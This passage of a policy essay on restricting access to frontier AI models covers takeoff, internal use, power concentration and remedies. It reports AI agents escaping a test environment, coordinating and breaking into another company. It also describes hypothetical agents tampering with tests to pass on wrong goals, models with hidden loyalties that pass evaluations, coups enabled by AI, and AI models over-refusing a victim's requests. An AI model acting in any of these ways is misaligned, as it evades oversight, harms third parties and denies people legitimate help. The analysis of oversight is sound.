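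AI research is unusual, though, because nearly all of it happens on computers and a program can often check the result. Chan and colleagues therefore think companies may automate it before most other work. So far, the figures from Anthropic fit that view better. Confinement would make this order more likely by keeping the best models out of ordinary jobs while researchers keep using them. Takeoff would then be much less obvious to the public.

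### A larger jump, or more time to prepare

If AI keeps improving while the public waits for access, people will face a bigger change when they get it. For years, OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing its models early and in stages. People learn what a model is good for by using it, and schools, employers and lawmakers can adjust to each version before the next one arrives. Public use also turns up faults that testers miss, as happened in Fable's first three days on sale.

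The size of the jump depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of the wait. If progress were ten times as fast, a hold as long as Anthropic's 63 days with Mythos-class models would cover as much improvement as 21 months do now. The public could then miss several generations of models during a hold that is barely noticeable today.

Toner would use the delay to prepare. Her suggestions include training the operators of power grids and water systems, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. The public doesn't need the model for any of this, but the people in charge need to know what it can do. A delay in release is therefore most useful when the developer announces the capability early, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. If a developer locked down a model in secret, society would have no warning and couldn't practice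 using it.

The two arguments are mostly about different problems. Early release helps people adapt to changes such as new ways of working, which are hard to study from a description. A delay helps people defend against specific attacks they can predict. Capability confinement tries to get both benefits. Bernardi and colleagues likewise recommend adaptation in addition to limits on the spread of AI, which they say delay beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

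Some defences need more time than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can carry out both software attacks and repairs at its own speed, whereas a virus spreads by itself and a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. Faster AI research would speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but would do much less to speed up making vaccines and giving them to people. A two-month delay might therefore give a browser maker enough time to repair its software but be of almost no use to a health service.

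*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the weak links that delay AI's economic gains may also bring its dangers forward, because an attacker has to damage only one essential link. AI that could only break into computers would add little to national output, but it could still shut down the financial system.

Toner doubts that preparation would be enough against several new threats at once, and is even less hopeful about AI that escapes human control. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but they have never had to deal with machines more capable than people.

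### What outsiders can no longer see

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that companies would use their most capable systems internally before anyone else had them, and that these systems would pose the greatest risk of people losing control. Writing on the same subject in November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo used *handoff* to mean the process of a company passing its research to AI agents until no person is involved.

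Companies are handing three kinds of work to agents at different speeds. Agents already write most of the code and do most of the checking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Only one or two in every thousand records are flagged, so people read at most about one record in a million. People still make most decisions about what to research and when to release a model, although in one Anthropic project the agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

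Pistillo and colleagues fear that an agent with the wrong goals could pass them on to a more capable successor by influencing its training and tampering with the tests meant to catch the problem. Nobody has seen this whole sequence happen, but internal agents have already done things their developers did not intend. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment this year, about 1,200 that were supposed to be working separately coordinated over a shared message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The usual limits on customers would not have prevented this, because the agents were internal.

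A public release lets outsiders test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI could compare open and closed models because they had access to both. When only the developer uses a model, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish. Companies publish different measures, so nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more. Anthropic reports the share of its research that AI leads, while OpenAI reports that its researchers use 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work.

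Chan and colleagues argue that existing disclosure rules don't fill the gap, because they either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to report. They want companies to tell governments and auditors how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, which would also improve the estimates of r. Lawfare similarly criticizes government reviews before release on the grounds that some of the most serious risks may come from models a company uses only internally.

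Confinement would also affect how fast AI appears to progress. If a company doubles its rate of progress but waits longer before each release, outsiders may see no acceleration for months and then a sudden jump. Officials who judge progress by public models would be slowest to notice a takeoff if they had kept the newest models off the market.

### Which restrictions slow takeoff

The effect of confinement on takeoff depends much more on what happens inside the developer than on how many customers it has. The table assumes that all leading developers follow the same rule.

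| Who can use the best model | Can developers use it for AI research? | Likely effect on takeoff | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the dangerous capabilities | Yes | Little change | Most of what the model can do |
| Approved sectors | Yes | Little change at first, then slower if lost revenue means fewer chips | What approved customers report |
| Only the developer and the government | Yes | Possibly faster at first, then slower unless the government pays | Almost nothing |
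| Approved sectors | No | Slower | What approved customers report |
| Everyone | Only after a wait | Slower | Most of what the model can do |

A lockdown that doesn't restrict research is the worst choice for anyone who wants a slow and visible takeoff. The public can no longer see the best models while the developer keeps improving them, and the loss of income may come too late to matter. If Chan and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold acceleration in a year and a half is roughly right, a developer could get through much of the takeoff on money it had already raised. A very small group would also control the results.

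The last row combines open sale with a limit on research, as Amodei's proposed waiting period does. This combination acts directly on the feedback loop while still letting the public use and test each model. If a developer normally takes six months to produce a new model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle by up to a third to a half. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model, and they would lose very little if it were nearly as good.

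Such a limit is also harder to enforce than a limit on sales, because closing accounts doesn't stop researchers inside the company, who already have access. The same agent can write a billing program or improve the training code, and an inspector would have to examine the company's internal records to tell which it had done. Anthropic's monitoring figures imply 50 to 100 million such records a week, so the inspector would also need AI to read them.

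## Who gains power when access is restricted

When only some people can use a powerful model, they and whoever chose them gain an advantage over everyone else. In 2026, that advantage went to AI developers, the US officials who helped choose users, and the approved organisations.

### What each group gained

A developer has its own model before anyone else and decides which customers get it next. Axios notes that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore give one security firm an advantage over its rival, though neither is known to have done this for an improper reason.

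Officials gained influence over customer lists and release dates, which gave them influence over the developers. According to RUSI, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone because developers have no common standard for access. A company that the government has just called a security risk is in a poor position to refuse. RUSI also suggests that giving the government early access may help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out.

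The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this influence. In one, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, it holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The center offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that the current arrangement would let an administration do such things in secret.

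Approved organisations can find their own security flaws early and sell better services than their competitors. This advantage probably fades soonest, because it shrinks once outsiders get an equivalent model. Some approved users also go beyond defending themselves. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

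### Companies left out

Large developers could plan their tests and launch dates around the unpublished federal framework, while smaller companies had to guess what it required. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups told President Trump that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to Public Citizen, on the left.

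Secrecy may also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer their models because they know too little about the process. The harm to small open-source developers is less certain, since the review reportedly exempts open-weight models.

Companies that use AI but don't develop it can lose out too. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), five Democrats write that after OpenAI's escaped agents broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests.

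Vetted access could have solved this problem, but only if the company had been approved before the attack, because a victim can't wait two days for a decision while someone is inside its network. The company was able to carry on with the Chinese model, which suggests that exclusion will often delay and inconvenience a firm more than it limits the firm's ability to defend itself. That would change if the closed models' lead grew.

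### Allies without a vote

The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost it days later because of the US export controls. The Commerce Department restored access for some trusted organisations on 26 June, but all of them were American, according to Chatham House. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit that month. Such a scheme would help the countries included, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a security gap between them and other countries.

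The United States also loses outside safety testing when it excludes allies. Chatham House points out that limits on foreign access cover foreign AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence available in a shared crisis. Britain's institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, is a useful tester.

European law offers a partial alternative to the American review, which depends on a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under published articles of the AI Act. But the office's right to inspect a model doesn't give a European hospital the right to use that model to patch its software.

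Some governments want models of their own. RUSI cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British group, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both were announced shortly before the export controls, so the shutdown didn't cause them, but it gave their supporters a good argument. RUSI doubts that they will bring real independence.

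Chinese open-weight models are a quicker option, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The senators note that the share price of one Chinese developer on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June shutdown. Investors may well have expected customers to want a supplier whose service Washington could not cut off, though the price could have risen for other reasons.

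### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A developer and a government can also restrain each other. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

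In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Trump and Hegseth went well beyond cancelling a contract with Anthropic. They declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

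Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on more than one law. The California judge blocked the government's measures on 27 March and set aside the designation in August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that relying on Claude was a security risk.

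Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove Anthropic's board the way they can remove a government. Anthropic counters that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

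Anthropic kept its terms, so a developer can refuse a government and survive. But the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. In June, a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, Chatham House reports. One company's refusal is a weak check when the government can turn to competitors and penalises any company that refuses.

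### How a small group could seize power

Coups normally need the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove much of this protection, even in an established democracy. The danger they describe is hypothetical, and it depends on AI that is more capable than people at a wide range of tasks. Their argument can be put in five steps:

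1. AI becomes better than human experts at hacking, planning, persuasion and designing weapons.
2. A few people, such as a company's leaders or a head of state, get exclusive access to it.
3. They use it to gain influence without needing a large human staff, whose members might object or leak the plan.
4. The government and armed forces hand more of their work to AI, including systems loyal to those few people.
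5. The group uses the loyal systems to take control, and too few people remain in important positions to stop it.

The loyalty in the fourth step can be open or secret. A head of state might openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Or a developer's leaders might secretly train a model to serve them. The model would behave normally in tests and act on its hidden loyalty only after the armed forces had started using it. If it also helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

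*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use unreleased models, describes a similar hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gain power. Limits on customers would not stop them because they work inside the company.

Exclusive access matters more for some parts of such a plan than for others. The times in the table are rough judgments based on how long the human and physical work would take.

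| Part of the plan | Does the group need exclusive access? | How long would it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into opponents' computers | Yes, or at least better tools than the defenders have | Perhaps weeks |
| Outmanoeuvring opponents in an election | Yes | Most of a campaign, so several months |
| Designing and building superior weapons | Yes | Probably years, because factories take time |
| Hiding a loyalty in a model | No, but it needs control of the training | Until the armed forces depend on the model, probably years |
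| Replacing officials and soldiers with obedient AI | No, but it needs control of government purchasing | Probably years |

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly two to eight months in 2026. That lead is long enough to break into computers, and perhaps to influence an election, but too short to re-equip an army. Even a short lead can have lasting effects, because an intruder may keep access to a network after the defenders get equally good tools.

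If AI research sped up, a lead of the same length would be more valuable because more progress would happen in that time. Elections would still take as long as they do now, and factories would speed up less than software, but the group in the lead would face much weaker opponents in anything done on a computer.

Competition makes it harder for the head of one company to get exclusive access to frontier AI, because rivals would usually have similar models. A government that controlled releases could block every company's while its own agencies kept using the models. Under such restrictions, the head of that government would therefore be a more likely source of danger than any single developer.

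The last two rows of the table are the hardest to address by widening access. Giving one person an army of robots would be dangerous even if millions of people had the same model as the government. Wide access helps mainly by letting outsiders look for hidden loyalties and by giving opponents comparable tools.

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers should train their models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, and enforce rules against misuse by their own staff. Outside experts should check models for secret loyalties. Developers should also share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a model with a secret loyalty would control only part of the system.

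These safeguards can conflict with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". A model that refuses an illegal order to suppress an election wouldn't violate such a contract, but it might if it refuses an order that the government says is legal and the developer considers illegal. Training models to side with the developer in such disputes would protect against a lawless president, but it would also give an unelected company influence over the army.

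### Why a few accountable users might be safer

People who favour restrictions worry that wider access would create many more possible attackers. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would want to destroy a city, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group.

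If exactly one person in a million belonged to this group, a model with a billion users would have about 1,000 of them. If instead 200 organisations had access, with 75 users each, the maximum in Anthropic's tier for professional attackers, there would be 15,000 users and about a 1.5% chance that any of them belonged to the group. Restricting access to a short list of organisations would therefore exclude nearly all of the people Bostrom is worried about. However, most of the 1,000 would lack the skill or patience to do much harm even with help, and a determined attacker might apply for a job at an approved organisation.

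Bostrom suggests limited measures for some dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. For a technology as easy to misuse as his imaginary bomb, he thinks a general solution would require constant surveillance of everyone. In his illustration, people wear cameras and microphones that AI monitors, for about $140 per person per year. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots stay in power, and that a captured world government might end political progress permanently. He also leaves open whether any technology this dangerous exists.

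*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It concludes that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, much as rival powers cooperated to keep nuclear material from them. A virologist could still use those capabilities after an identity check, and the developer could withdraw access for misuse.

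Hendrycks and colleagues don't want a single group to control the best AI. They oppose a secret government project to build superintelligence because China would detect it and might sabotage it or attack. They also doubt that traditional licensing would work, since good safeguards change every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They would instead make developers partly liable for serious harm done with their models. Their position is closest to capability confinement with several competing developers, which is much less dangerous than a lockdown in the coup scenario.

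### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that restrictions themselves concentrate power. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that many proposed defences against superintelligence require more concentrated corporate and government power and would leave society less resilient. He and Kapoor use *resilience* to mean the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

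The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that restrictions will keep expanding. To keep a capability from everyone it hasn't approved, a government has to control open-weight models as well as hosted ones. It may then want to approve every release, and perhaps to restrict where AI researchers can travel. Each new technology with dangerous uses would bring the same demands, so powers meant for one emergency could become permanent.

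They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people other than those who would cause it, and bypasses normal procedures. Lutnick's June order did all three. It was meant to prevent a future diversion to foreign spies, it cut off Anthropic's ordinary customers, and the Commerce Department issued it without an interagency review.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience comes from computer security. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers used them, but so did defenders, who had better access to their own systems and more reason to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same kind of help for schools, hospitals and power grids, including security tests and rewards for people who report flaws.

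This works less well in biology, where a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software patch. Narayanan and Kapoor would check DNA orders and track dangerous materials, because an attacker needs more than information. These measures are sensible, but they also restrict access. The disagreement in biology is therefore partly about what to restrict, and restricting dangerous materials affects far fewer people than restricting a general-purpose model.

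They admit that resilience is hard to achieve. Congress has to fund it and many agencies have to work together, while a restriction may need only one official's signature. This is a good explanation of why governments choose restrictions, but it is also a problem for relying on resilience instead. If the government doesn't pay for better defences, wide access will arm attackers before many hospitals are ready. A short restriction on the riskiest capabilities would give hospitals some time, if somebody used it to help them prepare.

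### What each remedy would prevent

In August, five senators asked the administration for its criteria for restricting access, its legal authority to do so, and a way for companies to challenge a decision. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction.

| Remedy | Abuse it makes harder | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Quietly favouring an ally or punishing a critic | Vague criteria, or officials who ignore them |
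| Appeal to courts | Cutting off a company or user without a lawful reason | Abuse that ends before the court rules |
| Access for legislatures and opposition parties | Giving only the ruling party the best tools | Use of newer models that nobody has announced |
| Audit of use | Using a model approved for defence against political opponents | Use that leaves no record, or auditors who answer to the abuser |
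| Expiry dates | Keeping a restriction after the reason for it has gone | Abuse before the date, or routine renewal |

The easiest first step would be for the government to publish its criteria for access. In the hypothetical case of the two party committees, this would show whether political organisations qualified at all. The government would also have to publish the names of approved users, or give them to an independent body, because fair criteria are little use if nobody can check who was approved. The criteria rarely need to be secret, although some names may have to be for security reasons.

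Courts can act quickly, but they don't always. The California judge blocked the government's measures against Anthropic 24 days after Hegseth's formal decision, while the appeals court in Washington took 206 days to rule on the procurement exclusion. In that time, an open-weight model could easily catch up with a restricted one, and an election could be over. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the Washington court did. An appeal is therefore most useful if a judge can suspend the restriction while the case continues.

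Giving Congress access would let its staff check the administration's claims. In June, House members had to ask Lutnick how Fable compared with other models. With their own access and a few technical experts, they could have compared the models themselves. Both parties would need access on the same terms, or the majority could use the model to strengthen its position. Each account adds some risk of a leak, but a few hundred for legislators would add little to the risk from thousands of corporate users.

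An audit is the only one of the five remedies that would directly reveal what approved users had done with a model. It would need to cover the developer's own staff and government agencies, because the people in the coup scenario already have access. It would also need records that go back further than Anthropic's 30 days of stored traffic, which may be enough to catch a hacker but not to reconstruct a year-long plot. DNA suppliers must keep records for eight years, which would be long enough. But years of AI conversations would reveal far more than DNA orders do, so auditors would need strict limits on what they could read.

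An expiry date requires whoever wants to keep a restriction to justify it. The June order had no end date. The one-year conditions in the 2020 satellite rule are a useful model, but a year would be too long for AI because open-weight models catch up so quickly. A limit of 60 or 90 days, with a public reason for each renewal, would be better.

None of the five would reliably expose a loyalty hidden in the model itself. To find one, experts would have to examine how the developer trained the model, and they might still miss it. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from a hidden loyalty that experts miss, but the Pentagon reduced its choice of suppliers when it excluded Anthropic.
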